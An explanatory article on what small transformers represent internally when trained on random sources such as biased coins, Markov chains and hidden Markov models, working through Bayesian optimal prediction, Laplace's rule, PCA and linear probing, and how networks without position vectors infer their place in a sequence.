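# What Small Transformers Represent Internally When Trained on Random Sequences

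## What is trained, on what data, and how is the inside read?

A transformer is the type of neural network behind present-day language models. It learns to predict the next item in a sequence. In a language model, the items, called tokens, are words and pieces of words. Nobody can write down the process that produces human text, so nobody can say exactly how good a prediction of the next word could be, or what a network would have to keep track of to make it. Some researchers instead train much smaller transformers on sequences from a random process they choose, such as repeated flips of a biased coin. They can then use probability theory to calculate the best possible prediction and the information needed to make it. They compare these results with the network's activations, the vectors of numbers it computes at each layer and position.

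The work combines two older lines of research. Mechanistic interpretability tries to reverse-engineer the computations of a trained network, and the theory of optimal prediction describes what any predictor must retain about the past.

### Prediction and loss

At every position in a sequence, the network takes in the tokens so far and puts out a probability for each token that could come next. The cross-entropy loss scores this forecast: it is the negative logarithm of the probability that the network gave to the token that actually came. With logarithms to base 2, the unit is the bit. A network that gives heads a probability of 0.8 loses 0.32 bits if the coin lands heads and 2.32 bits if it lands tails. Training averages the loss over many sequences and adjusts the network's weights, its learned numbers, in small steps that lower the average. (Much software uses natural logarithms and reports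 nats. One bit is about 0.693 nats.)

On a random source the average cannot reach zero. Suppose that the next token $x$ has the true probability $p(x)$ and that the network forecasts $\hat p(x)$. The expected loss is then

$$-\sum_x p(x)\log_2 \hat p(x) \;=\; H(p) + D(p\,\|\,\hat p).$$

The first term, the entropy $H(p) = -\sum_x p(x)\log_2 p(x)$, depends only on the source. The second, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, is the extra loss from a wrong forecast. It is zero when the forecast equals the true probabilities and positive otherwise, so the entropy is the optimal loss, the lowest average loss any predictor can reach.

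For a fair coin the optimal loss is exactly 1 bit per flip. For a coin that is known to land heads 70 per cent of the time it is

$$-0.7\log_2 0.7 - 0.3\log_2 0.3 \;\approx\; 0.360 + 0.521 \;=\; 0.881 \text{ bits}.$$

A network that treats this second coin as fair has an average loss of 1 bit per flip, 0.119 bits above the optimum. One that assigns heads a probability of 0.8 averages about 0.922 bits, 0.041 above the optimum. *Structure and Scale in Simplicial Sequence Modelling* (Farrugia-Roberts, 2026) tracks this excess over training. It computes the optimum and the network's loss on the same test sequences, which is sensible because some batches of random sequences happen to be easier to predict than others.

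### The parts of a small transformer

The networks in these studies are decoder-only transformers, which predict each token from the ones before it. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) describes this design as a running sum.

Each token enters the network as an embedding, a learned vector for that token. Most models add a second learned vector for the token's position. Many also place a start token before the data, which gives the network an input from which to predict the first flip. The coin-flip model in *Elicitation without Backpropagation* (2026) has three embeddings, for 0, 1 and the start token, and no position vectors. Piotrowski, Riechers and colleagues (2025), in *Constrained Belief Updates Explain Geometric Structures in Transformer Representations*, use position vectors but no start token.

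The residual stream is a vector at each position that starts as the embedding. Each layer has two components, attention and a feed-forward network, which add their outputs to this vector.

Attention is the only part that moves information from one position to another. At each position $s$ an attention head computes a key $k_s$, a query $q_s$ and a value $v_s$, all of them linear functions of the residual stream there. The weight that position $d$ places on an earlier position $s$ is

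$$A_{d,s} = \frac{e^{\,q_d\cdot k_s/\sqrt{h}}}{\sum_{s'\le d} e^{\,q_d\cdot k_{s'}/\sqrt{h}}},$$

where $h$ is the width of the head. The head then adds $\sum_{s\le d} A_{d,s}v_s$ to the residual stream at $d$. The weights are positive and sum to one, so this output is a weighted average of the values. If all the scores are equal, it is the plain average over everything so far. The restriction $s\le d$ makes the attention causal: no position can draw on tokens that come later, which would give away the answer. A layer may have several heads, each with its own matrices, and their outputs simply add up.

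The feed-forward network, often called an MLP (multi-layer perceptron), processes each position separately. It maps the position's vector to a wider one, typically four times as wide, applies a nonlinear function to every entry, and maps the result back to the original width. These steps can transform and rescale the information that attention has brought in from other positions.

After the last layer, a matrix called the readout, or unembedding, turns the final residual stream into one score per token. The softmax function converts these scores into probabilities by exponentiating them and dividing each result by the sum of the results. Most models also rescale the vectors between components, which is called layer normalisation. *Fully Interpretable Minimal Transformers* (2026) describes a working example with only one layer, one head, a vocabulary of 12 tokens and a residual stream of two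 numbers, so each activation can be plotted as a point on a plane.

### Sources, from no memory to hidden memory

The simplest source is a series of independent fair coin flips, such as HTTHTHHHTT. Past flips carry no information about the next one, so the best forecast is always that heads has probability one half.

A biased coin gives sequences such as HTHHHTHTH. If the bias is 0.7 in every training sequence, the network can store that number in its weights and ignore earlier flips. *What does a Bayes-filtered transformer believe?* (Aswadi, Ma and Wei, 2026) describes the usual way to vary the bias, which is to draw one at random from a fixed distribution, the prior, and then generate all the flips of one sequence with it. The network never receives the bias, so it has to infer it from the flips so far. Adapting to the current sequence in this way, with the weights unchanged, is called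 in-context learning.

In a Markov chain, the next token depends on the current one. For example, a two-token chain that repeats its last token with probability 0.9 produces long runs, such as AAAAAABBBBBBBBAAAA. Both tokens are equally common overall, so a predictor that used only their frequencies would have an average loss of 1 bit per token, compared with 0.469 bits for one that used the last token. Gibson, Cui and Reddy (2026), in *Distinct mechanisms underlying in-context learning in transformers*, call these two kinds of information one-point statistics (how often each token occurs) and two-point statistics (how often each token follows any given token). They train transformers on ten-token chains with many different tables of transition probabilities, so a network has to infer from the sequence which transitions are likely.

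A hidden Markov model (HMM) also moves at random from state to state, but an observer sees only the tokens it emits, not the states. *Transformers Represent Belief State Geometry in their Residual Stream* (Shai, Marzen and colleagues, 2024) illustrates this with a source that repeatedly emits a 0, a 1 and then a random bit, as in 011010010011. An observer who sees a single 0 cannot tell whether it is the fixed 0 or the random bit. After 00, the observer can infer that the first 0 was the random bit and the second was the fixed 0, so the next token must be 1. Once the observer knows the source's position in the cycle, two of every three tokens are certain, and the optimal loss averages one third of a bit per token.

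Most HMM studies use a less orderly source, Mess3, which has three latent states and three tokens. In the version that Shai, Marzen and colleagues use, the source stays in its current state with probability 0.9 and moves to each of the others with probability 0.05. It then emits the resulting state's own token with probability 0.85 and each of the other two tokens with probability 0.075. A typical stretch is AAAACAAABBBBABB. An observer can never be sure whether the lone C is a stray token or a brief visit to another state.

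Some later work uses even more complex data. In *Transformers learn factored representations*, Shai, Amdahl-Culleton and colleagues (2026) run five small sources side by side and combine their outputs into a single token. The networks are still small, as these sizes show. Width is the number of entries in the residual stream.

| Study | Source | Layers | Width | Sequence length |
|---|---|---|---|---|
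| *Elicitation without Backpropagation* | Coin, bias varies | 1 | 64 | 2,000 |
| Piotrowski and colleagues | Mess3 | 1 | 64 | up to 10 |
| Gibson and colleagues | Markov chains | 2 | 64 | up to 256 |
| Shai, Marzen and colleagues | Mess3 and another HMM | 4 | 64 | 10 |
| Shai, Amdahl-Culleton and colleagues | Five sources at once | 4 | 120 | 8 (also 33 and 101) |

Attention heads can be narrower than the residual stream, and those in the model of Shai, Marzen and colleagues have a width of 8. A computer can generate as much training data as needed. Farrugia-Roberts, for example, trained 16 networks of about 142,000 parameters each on Mess3 for 10 million steps, with 64 new sequences at every step.

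### Why a random source makes a good test

Partly random sequences are useful for studying prediction because the best forecast can be known at every position. When the parameters of the source vary from sequence to sequence, the best forecast is the Bayesian one, which averages the forecasts under each possible parameter value, weighting each value by how well it accounts for the tokens so far. Feder and Urbanke (2026), in *Learning Source Structure*, show that this predictor is the only one that minimises the expected training loss, and that it can be calculated from the family of sources and the prior before any network is trained.

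Fresh random data also prevents a network from succeeding by memorization. Agarwal, Dalal and Misra (2025), in *The Bayesian Geometry of Transformer Attention*, call such tasks "Bayesian wind tunnels", after the controlled setting in which engineers test aircraft. In one of their tasks, every sequence follows a new random pairing of 20 inputs with 20 outputs. The training set contains 100,000 of the roughly $2.4\times10^{18}$ possible pairings, so a new sequence almost certainly follows a pairing the network has not seen.

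The mathematics determines the optimum but does not guarantee that a network will reach it. Agarwal and colleagues note that their proof holds for any architecture, so it does not show whether a particular one can represent or learn the optimum. *Attention with Markov* (2024) shows that single-layer transformers trained on Markov data can have bad local minima, where no small change to the weights improves the model even though much better weights exist.

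For the study of activations, the more important point is that theory also gives the ideal summary of the past. *Toward a Theoretical Understanding of Transformer Attention* (2026) works through a case with two coins. One lands A with probability 0.8 and the other with probability 0.2, and a fair choice between them decides which coin produces the whole sequence. Before any flip, the forecast for A is 0.5. After a single A the probability of the first coin rises to 0.8, and the forecast becomes $0.8\times0.8 + 0.2\times0.2 = 0.68$. In general, if $s$ is the number of As minus the number of Bs, the probability of the first coin is

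$$\frac{4^s}{1+4^s}.$$

The predictions depend on the past only through $s$. The sequences AABAA and BAAAA both have $s=3$, so both give the first coin a probability of 0.985 and the next A a probability of 0.791. A quantity like $s$, which predicts the future as well as the entire past does, is a sufficient statistic. For an HMM, the corresponding summary is the belief state, the probability distribution over the latent states given the tokens so far.

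This predicts that an activation containing only the ideal summary would be identical after AABAA and after BAAAA. Real networks may well keep more, because the loss penalizes a network only for discarding useful information.

A network's forecasts alone cannot show what it represents internally. Aswadi and colleagues point out that the forecast for the next flip of a coin depends only on the average of an observer's beliefs about the bias. An observer who is nearly certain that the coin is fair and one who has no idea of its bias would both give heads a probability of one half. Feder and Urbanke similarly caution that the match in loss in their own results does not establish that the network carries out the Bayesian calculation.

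### Two ways to read activations

The individual entries in an activation of 64 numbers are hard to interpret and have no special status. Elhage and colleagues explain that the network would make the same predictions if one rotated the entire residual stream, along with every matrix that reads from it or writes to it. Researchers therefore look for meaningful directions in the space of activations, using two standard tools.

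Principal component analysis (PCA) finds the direction along which a cloud of activations varies most, then the direction at right angles to it along which the remaining variation is greatest, and so on. As an invented example, take a network of width 2 with these activations after four short sequences of flips:

| Flips so far | Activation | Heads minus tails |
|---|---|---|
| HT | (4, 4) | 0 |
| TH | (−4, −4) | 0 |
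| H | (1, −1) | 1 |
| T | (−1, 1) | −1 |

The squared distances from the centre add up to 68, of which 64 lies along the diagonal where both entries rise together and 4 along the other diagonal. The first principal component is therefore the rising diagonal, which explains 64/68, or 94 per cent, of the variance. Piotrowski and colleagues apply the same method to their networks' activations for every possible input of up to ten tokens. For one setting of Mess3, three directions out of 64 account for 98 per cent of the variance just before the readout. The activations therefore lie mostly in a small part of the available space, although PCA alone does not identify what those directions represent.

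A linear probe is fitted to a quantity the researcher chooses in advance. It is a weighted sum of the activation's entries plus a constant, with the weights fitted to bring the result as close as possible to the known value. In the example above, suppose the quantity is the number of heads minus the number of tails. The probe "half the first entry minus half the second" gives 0, 0, 1 and −1, which is exactly right in all four cases. It reads along the falling diagonal, which has only 6 per cent of the variance. The first principal component separates HT from TH and carries no information about this quantity.

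PCA uses no labels and finds the directions in which the activations vary most, whether or not they are of interest. A probe needs labels for a quantity the researcher chooses in advance. It can detect that quantity even when it accounts for little of the variation, but it will not reveal anything else.

For a quantity with several parts, such as a belief state $b$ over three latent states, the probe becomes a matrix $W$ and a constant vector $c$. Shai, Marzen and colleagues choose $W$ and $c$ to minimise the sum of $\|b_i-(Wa_i+c)\|^2$ over all activations $a_i$ and their corresponding belief states $b_i$. The average of these squared errors measures how well the probe fits.

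A good fit needs checking, since a probe with many weights can match a small set of labels by chance, and a wide activation may simply store the tokens themselves. *What Should Embeddings Embed?* (2024) recovered sufficient statistics from activations of width 128, then tested separately whether memorised tokens could explain this success. To check for chance fits, Shai, Marzen and colleagues fitted their probe on 20 per cent of the data and found that it worked about as well on the other 80 per cent. They also shuffled the belief states among the input sequences and refitted the probe, which then mapped every activation to the same central point.

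## What does a network track when it predicts flips of a biased coin?

What a network has to track depends on what varies between training sequences. If every sequence comes from the same coin, fair or biased, the best forecast is a constant that the weights can store. For a fair coin, the readout gives both tokens the same score. For a coin that lands heads 70 per cent of the time, the score for heads must exceed the score for tails by $\ln(0.7/0.3)\approx0.847$. Ray, Riechers and Shai, of the research group Simplex, point out that a known coin has only one latent state, so the belief state is always 1. The activations may still differ between HHT and TTH because the two tokens have different embeddings, so such differences are not evidence that the network tracks anything.

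When the coin's bias changes from one sequence to the next, the network needs to summarise the flips so far in its activations, and the ideal summary can be derived exactly.

### The optimal rule for an unknown coin

Suppose that the true bias $\theta$ is equally likely to lie anywhere between 0 and 1. For a given $\theta$, a particular sequence of $n$ flips with $k$ heads has probability $\theta^k(1-\theta)^{n-k}$. Averaging over all values of $\theta$ gives

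$$P(\text{sequence}) = \int_0^1 \theta^k(1-\theta)^{n-k}\,d\theta = \frac{k!\,(n-k)!}{(n+1)!}.$$

This result can also be derived without calculus. If $n+1$ points are placed at random on the line from 0 to 1, the position of the first can serve as $\theta$, and each of the others counts as heads if it lands to the left of the first, which happens with probability $\theta$. The first point is equally likely to have any rank among the $n+1$, so every number of heads from 0 to $n$ has probability $1/(n+1)$. Dividing that probability equally among the $n!/(k!(n-k)!)$ sequences with $k$ heads gives the formula.

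Feder and Urbanke obtain the forecast by dividing the probability of the sequence followed by a head by the probability of the sequence itself:

$$P(\text{heads next}) = \frac{(k+1)!\,(n-k)!\,/\,(n+2)!}{k!\,(n-k)!\,/\,(n+1)!} = \frac{k+1}{n+2}.$$

This is Laplace's rule of succession, which means adding one imaginary head and one imaginary tail to the real flips and then taking the fraction of heads.

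After 7 heads in 10 flips the forecast is $8/12\approx0.667$. After 70 heads in 100 flips it is $71/102\approx0.696$. The empirical bias is 0.7 in both cases, so it cannot determine the forecast by itself. The rule can also be written as

$$\frac{k+1}{n+2} = \frac{n}{n+2}\cdot\frac{k}{n} \;+\; \frac{2}{n+2}\cdot\frac12,$$

a weighted average of the empirical bias and one half. The weight on the empirical bias is 0.83 after 10 flips and 0.98 after 100. A network therefore needs its position in the sequence as well as the fraction of heads.

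Using the position helps most at the start. A predictor that forecast the observed fraction of heads would give tails a probability of zero after a single head. Tails follows a single head one time in three, and the loss would then be infinite. After 7 heads in 10 flips, forecasting 0.7 instead of 0.667 adds an average of only 0.0037 bits to the loss. After 70 heads in 100 flips, forecasting the observed fraction adds about 0.00005 bits. Training therefore strongly favors handling the first few positions correctly but barely favors distinguishing position 100 from position 110.

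The order of the flips does not matter. HHT, HTH and THH each have probability 1/12 and lead to a forecast of 3/5. The pair $(n,k)$ is therefore a sufficient statistic, as are the counts of heads and tails. Sequences whose probability does not depend on order are called exchangeable. Aswadi and colleagues cite de Finetti's theorem, which shows that any infinite exchangeable sequence of heads and tails behaves like flips of a coin with a randomly drawn bias. Ignoring the order is therefore right for every prior over coins.

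A different prior changes the forecast from the same counts. *Induction Heads Interpolate N-Grams* (2026) describes a family of priors for Markov chains under which the best rule adds a constant $\alpha$ to every count. For a coin with $k$ heads in $n$ flips, this gives $(k+\alpha)/(n+2\alpha)$, which is Laplace's rule when $\alpha=1$. If $\alpha=10$, most coins are nearly fair, and 7 heads in 10 flips raise the forecast only to $17/30\approx0.567$. Some priors make position unnecessary. If the only possible coins are the two mirror-image coins from the previous section, the forecast depends only on the number of heads minus the number of tails.

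### Do trained transformers follow the rule?

The forecasts of trained transformers match those of the Bayesian rule very closely. Feder and Urbanke trained a two-layer transformer of width 64 on 1.28 million sequences of 257 flips, with each bias drawn uniformly. Over 256 forecasts, its total loss differed from that of the Bayesian rule by $-0.0002\pm0.0014$ bits, which is indistinguishable from zero. The average divergence between the two forecasts was about 0.000012 bits. Replacing the Bayesian forecast of 0.696 with the observed frequency of 0.7 after 70 heads in 100 flips gives a divergence about four times as large. To agree this closely, the transformer's forecasts must depend on position as well as on the fraction of heads so far.

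They also trained a second network of the same size on coins with a bias of either 0.2 or 0.8, and tested both networks on sequences from those two coins. Over 256 forecasts, the network trained on the two coins had a total loss 2.293 bits lower than the one trained on all biases. The corresponding difference between the two Bayesian rules was 2.290 bits. Each network had learned to turn counts into forecasts in the way that suited its training data.

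Aswadi and colleagues tested whether a network's successive forecasts are consistent with each other. They took a transformer trained on flips of coins with uniformly drawn biases, gave it a short prompt, let it generate a long continuation by sampling from its own forecasts, and recorded the fraction of ones in the whole sequence. Each continuation gives one sample of the bias implied by the network's forecasts. After a prompt with 5 ones and 27 zeros, the samples closely followed the correct posterior, which has a mean of 0.176 and a standard deviation of 0.064. With an empty prompt, they were close to the uniform prior.

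The spread of these samples also depends on position. Under Laplace's rule, a new head after $n$ flips raises a forecast of $p$ by $(1-p)/(n+3)$, so each flip carries less weight than the one before. A network that reacted to the 33rd flip as strongly as to the third would produce much too wide a distribution.

These tests establish which quantities affect the output. They leave open how the activations are arranged.

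### What principal components should show

After $n$ flips, the number of heads $k$ can take $n+1$ values. The 2,047 different sequences of up to ten flips therefore share just 66 possible pairs $(n,k)$. If a network's activations encoded only this pair, the 2,047 sequences would produce 66 distinct activations.

The forecasts show how those points could be laid out:

| Flips so far | Possible forecasts for heads |
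|---|---|
| 0 | 1/2 |
| 1 | 1/3, 2/3 |
| 2 | 1/4, 1/2, 3/4 |
| 3 | 1/5, 2/5, 3/5, 4/5 |
| 10 | 1/12, 2/12, …, 11/12 |

The points form a fan when plotted with position on one axis and the forecast on the other. The fan starts at a single point and widens quickly at first, then more slowly as its edges approach 0 and 1. A head leads to a higher point at the next step and a tail to a lower one, and HT and TH lead to the same point. At any given step, the forecast increases linearly with the empirical bias, so the forecast axis also orders the points by empirical bias.

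Would PCA find these two axes? Take a simple case in which the activation is

$$a = c + n\,u + (\text{heads} - \text{tails})\,v,$$

where $c$ is a constant vector and $u$ and $v$ are directions of equal length at right angles to each other. Swapping heads and tails reverses the last term and leaves the position unchanged. If the prior treats heads and tails alike, the two quantities are therefore uncorrelated, and the principal components are exactly $u$ and $v$.

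Whether position or heads minus tails is the first component depends on the test data. If positions 0 to 10 are equally common, position has variance 10. When biases are drawn uniformly, every number of heads is equally likely at step $n$, so heads minus tails has variance $n(n+2)/3$, which averages 15 over the eleven positions. Heads minus tails is then the first component and explains 60 per cent of the variance. If the same network is given flips of a fair coin, heads minus tails has variance $n$ at step $n$, which averages 5, so position becomes the first component and explains 67 per cent.

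A real network could differ from this picture in several ways. Its representation of position may follow a curve, which would spread over more than two components. If $u$ and $v$ are not at right angles, PCA will mix them. The embedding of the latest flip also enters the residual stream directly, so HT and TH will give different activations unless later layers remove it. The plot would then contain two shifted copies of the fan, one for sequences ending in heads and one for those ending in tails, with $2n$ points at step $n$ instead of $n+1$.

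The layer matters as well. To reproduce Laplace's rule, the final scores for heads and tails must differ by

$$\ln\frac{k+1}{n-k+1},$$

which is 0.693 after 7 heads in 10 flips and 0.829 after 70 in 100. This is a single number. A transformer could discard everything else before the readout, leaving its final activations on a line, with HT and HHTT at the same point because both call for a forecast of one half. The fan is more likely to appear at an intermediate stage, where the network still needs both quantities to calculate the forecast.

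### What studies of activations have found

The clearest picture of the fan comes from an LSTM, an older type of recurrent network that reads one token at a time and carries a memory of fixed size from each step to the next. In *Meta-learning of Sequential Strategies*, Ortega, Wang and colleagues (2019) first worked out the smallest machine that could predict flips of a coin with unknown bias. Its states are the possible pairs of heads and tails counts, and its predictions follow Laplace's rule. They then trained an LSTM with 20 cells on 100,000 sequences of ten flips and projected its memory onto the first two eigenvectors, as in PCA. The plot closely resembled the theoretical lattice of counts.

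There is a stronger reason to expect this lattice in a recurrent network than in a transformer, because a recurrent network can use earlier flips only through its memory. The forecast is 0.5 both after one head in two flips and after 50 heads in 100, but another head should raise the first forecast to 0.6 and the second only to 0.505. A recurrent network therefore has to keep the two situations distinct in its memory, while a transformer can represent them identically because its attention can access all the earlier flips again at the next position.

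The result is not guaranteed even for recurrent networks. Ortega and colleagues note that the training loss does not require a network to merge histories that lead to the same forecasts, and that training from different random starting weights can produce different state machines. The loss also does not determine how a network behaves on sequences longer than those used in training.

No published study seems to have shown the same fan in the principal components of a transformer trained on coin flips. The closest evidence comes from linear probes, and *What Should Embeddings Embed?* gives a reason to expect such probes to work. At a fixed position $n$, Laplace's rule gives a different forecast for each number of heads $k$, so if a network computes the forecast perfectly from an activation, that activation must contain enough information to recover $k$.

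That work used three-layer transformers. For sequences of coin flips, a linear probe on the last token's activation recovered the mean of the flips (the empirical bias), even for coins drawn from a different prior. This is evidence for a direction that follows empirical bias. It gives little evidence about the position axis, because the probe always read the last token and all the sequences had the same length.

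The same work's check for memorised tokens is relevant to the possibility of shifted fans. For sequences of numbers drawn from a bell curve, a probe on the activation at the tenth token recovered the tenth number perfectly but the previous nine only roughly. The activation still contained the latest token alongside the summary of the whole sequence. If coin-flip networks do the same, a plot of their activations would separate HT from TH, even though the ideal summary does not.

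A network can also keep information after it stops affecting the best prediction. The forum post *toy transformers may represent belief state geometry* reports that one small transformer did this in its residual stream. It dropped the information only when the experimenter restricted its capacity enough, starting with the oldest. A residual stream of width 64 has far more room than two numbers require, so extra structure in a coin-flip network would not be surprising.

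### How attention can compute the fraction of heads

A single attention head can calculate the empirical bias. Suppose it gives equal weight to all $n$ flips, and its value vectors are $v_H$ for heads and $v_T$ for tails. Its output is

$$\frac{k}{n}v_H + \frac{n-k}{n}v_T \;=\; v_T + \frac{k}{n}\,(v_H - v_T).$$

Every possible output lies on the line between $v_T$ and $v_H$, and its position on that line gives the empirical bias, so a linear probe could recover the bias exactly. The feed-forward network can turn the bias into scores for the next token.

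Gibson and colleagues found this kind of circuit in a trained transformer, although their data were ten-token Markov chains. For a time early in training, with almost any number of training chains, their networks' forecasts came closest to a rule based only on how often each token had occurred. To find out how the network produced these forecasts, they treated its components as a graph and recorded the vector that passed along each connection. They then replaced one vector at a time with its average over a batch of sequences and measured how much the forecast changed, to see how much it depended on that connection.

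In this phase, the first attention layer averaged almost evenly over the sequence, with no special weight on the previous token. The first feed-forward layer turned the resulting token frequencies directly into scores for the next token. The current token had essentially no influence beyond its share of those frequencies. This rule wastes information in a Markov chain, where the next token depends on the current one, and most of the networks later replaced it with a better one. The rule is exactly right for a coin, though, because the latest flip should count no more than any other.

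This circuit appears so early because the network needs little training to compute token frequencies. Gibson and colleagues analysed a reduced version of the network with two attention layers, no feed-forward layers and a handful of learned numbers. At the start of training, its attention scores are all equal, so each layer already averages over all positions so far. The input can reach the output by four routes, and three of them initially deliver the same average. The fourth repeats the current token, which makes the forecasts worse on average for these chains, and training quickly reduces its weight to zero.

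It is reasonable to infer that a transformer trained on coins would use the same method, but Gibson and colleagues did not test that case. Feder and Urbanke similarly propose that attention accumulates the counts and the feed-forward layers learn to map these counts to the forecasts that the prior requires. They present this as a hypothesis and suggest testing it by comparing attention patterns and activations with the statistics that the Bayesian rule needs.

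Laplace's rule depends on the number of flips, $n$, as well as the fraction that are heads, but pooling does not supply $n$. Attention computes an average, so the output in the formula above is the same after 7 heads in 10 flips as after 70 in 100. Laplace's rule gives a forecast of 0.667 in the first case and 0.696 in the second. To produce both forecasts, the feed-forward network must also get $n$ from another source, such as the position vectors or the start token.

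## How does the network know its place in the sequence?

Laplace's rule requires both the fraction of flips that were heads and $n$, the number of flips so far. Evenly weighted attention provides only the fraction. Some transformers receive their position as part of the input, while others have to compute it from a side effect of causal attention.

### Position vectors and distances

The explicit method adds a vector $p_j$ to the embedding of whatever token stands at position $j$. Kazemnejad, Padhi and colleagues (2023), in *The Impact of Positional Encoding on Length Generalization in Transformers*, set out the two usual versions. In one, training adjusts every entry of every $p_j$, just as it adjusts the token embeddings. In the other, a fixed formula supplies the entries in pairs, and pair number $i$ is

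$$\bigl(\sin(j\,\omega_i),\ \cos(j\,\omega_i)\bigr), \qquad \omega_i = 10000^{-2i/d},$$

where $d$ is the width of the residual stream. Each pair of sine and cosine goes round a circle as $j$ increases. The fast pairs separate neighbouring positions and the slow ones separate distant positions, much like the hands of a clock. With either version, the feed-forward network receives the position vector along with the fraction of heads, which is all that Laplace's rule needs.

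Many language models instead use relative encodings, which change the attention scores according to the distance between two tokens. Rotary encoding rotates each query and key by an angle proportional to its position, so position affects their dot product only through the difference between their positions. ALiBi lowers each score in proportion to the distance.

Without position vectors or a start token, a transformer cannot determine $n$, the number of flips so far, from a run of heads. Every token in the run has the same embedding and therefore the same value vector, and any weighted average of identical vectors is that same vector. The argument repeats at each layer, so the activations are identical at every position. The network must therefore make the same forecast after one head as after 100, but Laplace's rule gives 2/3 after one head and 101/102 after 100.

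### Signals from the causal mask

The causal mask lets position $n$ draw on exactly $n$ tokens, which affects the size of the average. Suppose that every token has its own random vector, with independent entries of mean zero and variance $\sigma^2$. Each entry of the average of $n$ such vectors has variance

$$\frac{1}{n^2}\cdot n\sigma^2 = \frac{\sigma^2}{n}.$$

The entries of later averages lie closer to zero, so their spread indicates the position.

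*Latent Positional Information is in the Self-Attention Variance of Transformer Language Models* (Chi, Fan and colleagues, 2023) derives how the variance of self-attention output falls with position in a transformer with random initial weights. The attention scores in such a network are so small that the attention weights are nearly equal. With a width of 768 and the paper's initial weights, the variance at position $m$ is about $0.094/m$. The difference between neighbouring positions soon becomes small. Position 11 has 9 per cent less variance than position 10, but position 501 has only 0.2 per cent less than position 500.

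Chi and colleagues show that this signal can survive layer normalisation, which rescales every activation to a standard spread. The residual stream adds the token's own embedding to the attention output. The embedding has the same variance at every position, while the averaged attention output shrinks along the sequence, so the ratio between the two still depends on position after rescaling.

The derivation assumes that all the input tokens are different, but a sequence of coin flips has only two distinct tokens. The average of the flips then depends only on the fraction of heads instead of shrinking towards zero, so $n$ cannot be inferred from its spread.

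A start token solves the problem. Suppose that a head attends evenly to the start token and to $n$ flips, of which $k$ are heads. The heads, the tails and the start token receive these shares of the attention:

$$a=\frac{k}{n+1},\qquad b=\frac{n-k}{n+1},\qquad c=\frac{1}{n+1}.$$

The head's output is $a\,v_H + b\,v_T + c\,v_S$, where $v_S$ is the value vector of the start token. As long as the three value vectors do not lie on one line, this output determines all three shares. The odds of heads under Laplace's rule are then

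$$\frac{k+1}{n-k+1} = \frac{a+c}{b+c}.$$

The start token's share, $c$, counts as both the imaginary head and the imaginary tail. After 7 heads in 10 flips, the shares are $a = 7/11$ for heads, $b = 3/11$ for tails and $c = 1/11$. Adding $c$ to both $a$ and $b$ gives odds of 8/4 = 2 and a forecast of 0.667. After 70 heads in 100 flips, $c$ is only 1/101, so the odds are 71/31, or about 2.29, and the forecast is 0.696. To produce these forecasts, the feed-forward network would have to approximate $\ln(a+c)$ and $\ln(b+c)$, which can serve as the scores for heads and tails. For a prior that adds $\alpha$ imaginary flips of each kind, $\alpha c$ replaces $c$.

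This derivation shows what a single layer could do, without showing that trained networks do it. Kazemnejad and colleagues prove a related result for sequences of any kind. With a start token and no position vectors, some setting of the weights lets the first layer calculate absolute position. In their construction, one entry of the embedding is 1 for the start token and 0 for everything else, so averaging that entry with equal weights gives $1/(n+1)$. The proof does not show that training finds this solution. Their trained networks without position vectors had attention patterns most similar to those of networks with a learned relative encoding.

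In *On the Emergence of Position Bias in Transformers*, Wu, Wang and colleagues (2025) doubt that the causal mask works like a position encoding at all. They trained two-layer networks on a retrieval task in which the relevant item was always either first or last. Networks with sinusoidal vectors or rotary encoding learned to favour both ends, while those with the causal mask alone learned to favour only the first position. However, the sequences had no start token, so the experiment does not test the construction above.

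Some evidence suggests that start tokens provide position information in large models. In *Where does Absolute Position come from in decoder-only Transformers?*, Ruscio, Nanni and Silvestri (2026) studied three models with rotary encoding. They measured how much of the variance in attention absolute position explains beyond a fit that already has a free parameter for every distance. It explained a further 25 to 31 per cent at the first five positions, but no more than 8 per cent at the next seven. Part of this came from the mask, because the sum in the denominator of the attention formula has more terms at later positions. To isolate the rest, they removed the mask. Replacing the start token's embedding with that of a random token then cut the remaining effect at the first five positions by 40 per cent in one model. Laplace's rule also depends most on $n$ at these early positions, although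 Ruscio and colleagues did not trace the effect to the models' predictions.

### Probing networks without position vectors

In *Transformer Language Models without Positional Encodings Still Learn Positional Information*, Haviv, Ram and colleagues (2022) trained a small feed-forward network as a probe on each layer of their language models to identify which of 1,024 positions a token occupied. The probe did no better than chance at the input, but it could read position within four layers. Much of the positional information disappeared in the final layers.

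To rule out the possibility that these models learned about position from the text, Chi and colleagues froze a transformer at its random initial weights, gave it random vectors as input and trained only the probe. In sequences of 512 vectors, always guessing the middle position would be wrong by 128 places on average. The probe's error was smaller and fell further as the number of layers increased. Chi and colleagues also trained a model on web text. Its lowest layer still attended almost evenly, with variance that declined with position, but its higher layers did not match the theory.

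*Position Information Emerges in Causal Transformers Without Positional Encodings* (Zuo, Guerzhoy and Guerzhoy, 2025) proposes a different signal, which is that nearby activations are more similar than distant ones. The averages at positions 10 and 11 share ten vectors and differ by one. If the vectors have the same length and are at right angles to each other, the cosine similarity between the averages of the first $m$ and the first $n$ is $\sqrt{m/n}$ for $m\le n$, which is 0.95 for positions 10 and 11 and 0.5 for positions 10 and 40.

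One study tested six-layer transformers on tasks such as reversing a string of digits. For each position, it compared pairs of earlier positions and counted how often the nearer one had an activation more similar to that of the original position. Chance would give 50 per cent. After the first layer, the average was 97 to 99 per cent in untrained networks and 80 to 95 per cent in trained ones, depending on the task.

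Variance passed an equivalent test in untrained networks but became unreliable with training. In the last layer of the trained networks, it put positions in the right order in only 43 to 85 per cent of pairs, compared with 76 to 85 per cent for similarity. In one example, the variance even increased with position. From the second layer of the trained networks onwards, a probe given only the variance performed worse than one given the whole activation, so the activations must contain position information that the variance misses.

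A probe based on similarity to the final activation did best in nearly every layer. It was still imperfect, even though the networks could solve tasks that depend on exact positions. Zuo and colleagues therefore conclude that neither similarity nor variance is likely to be the full explanation. Similarity is a relation between two activations, so a later layer would have to compare them to use it. Like variance, it depends on the tokens having different vectors, so after a run of identical flips with no start token, all the activations are equally similar.

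### Separating position from content

A plot of a network's activations mixes position with everything else. Song and Zhong (2024), in *Uncovering hidden geometry in Transformers via disentangling position and context*, separate them by taking averages. They write the activation at position $t$ of sequence $s$ as

$$h_{s,t} = \mu + \text{pos}_t + \text{ctx}_s + \text{resid}_{s,t}.$$

Here $\mu$ is the mean of all activations in the layer. The position mean $\text{pos}_t$ is the average activation at position $t$ across all sequences, minus $\mu$. The context mean $\text{ctx}_s$ is the average activation over all positions of sequence $s$, minus $\mu$. The remainder is what is left of each activation after subtracting these three terms.

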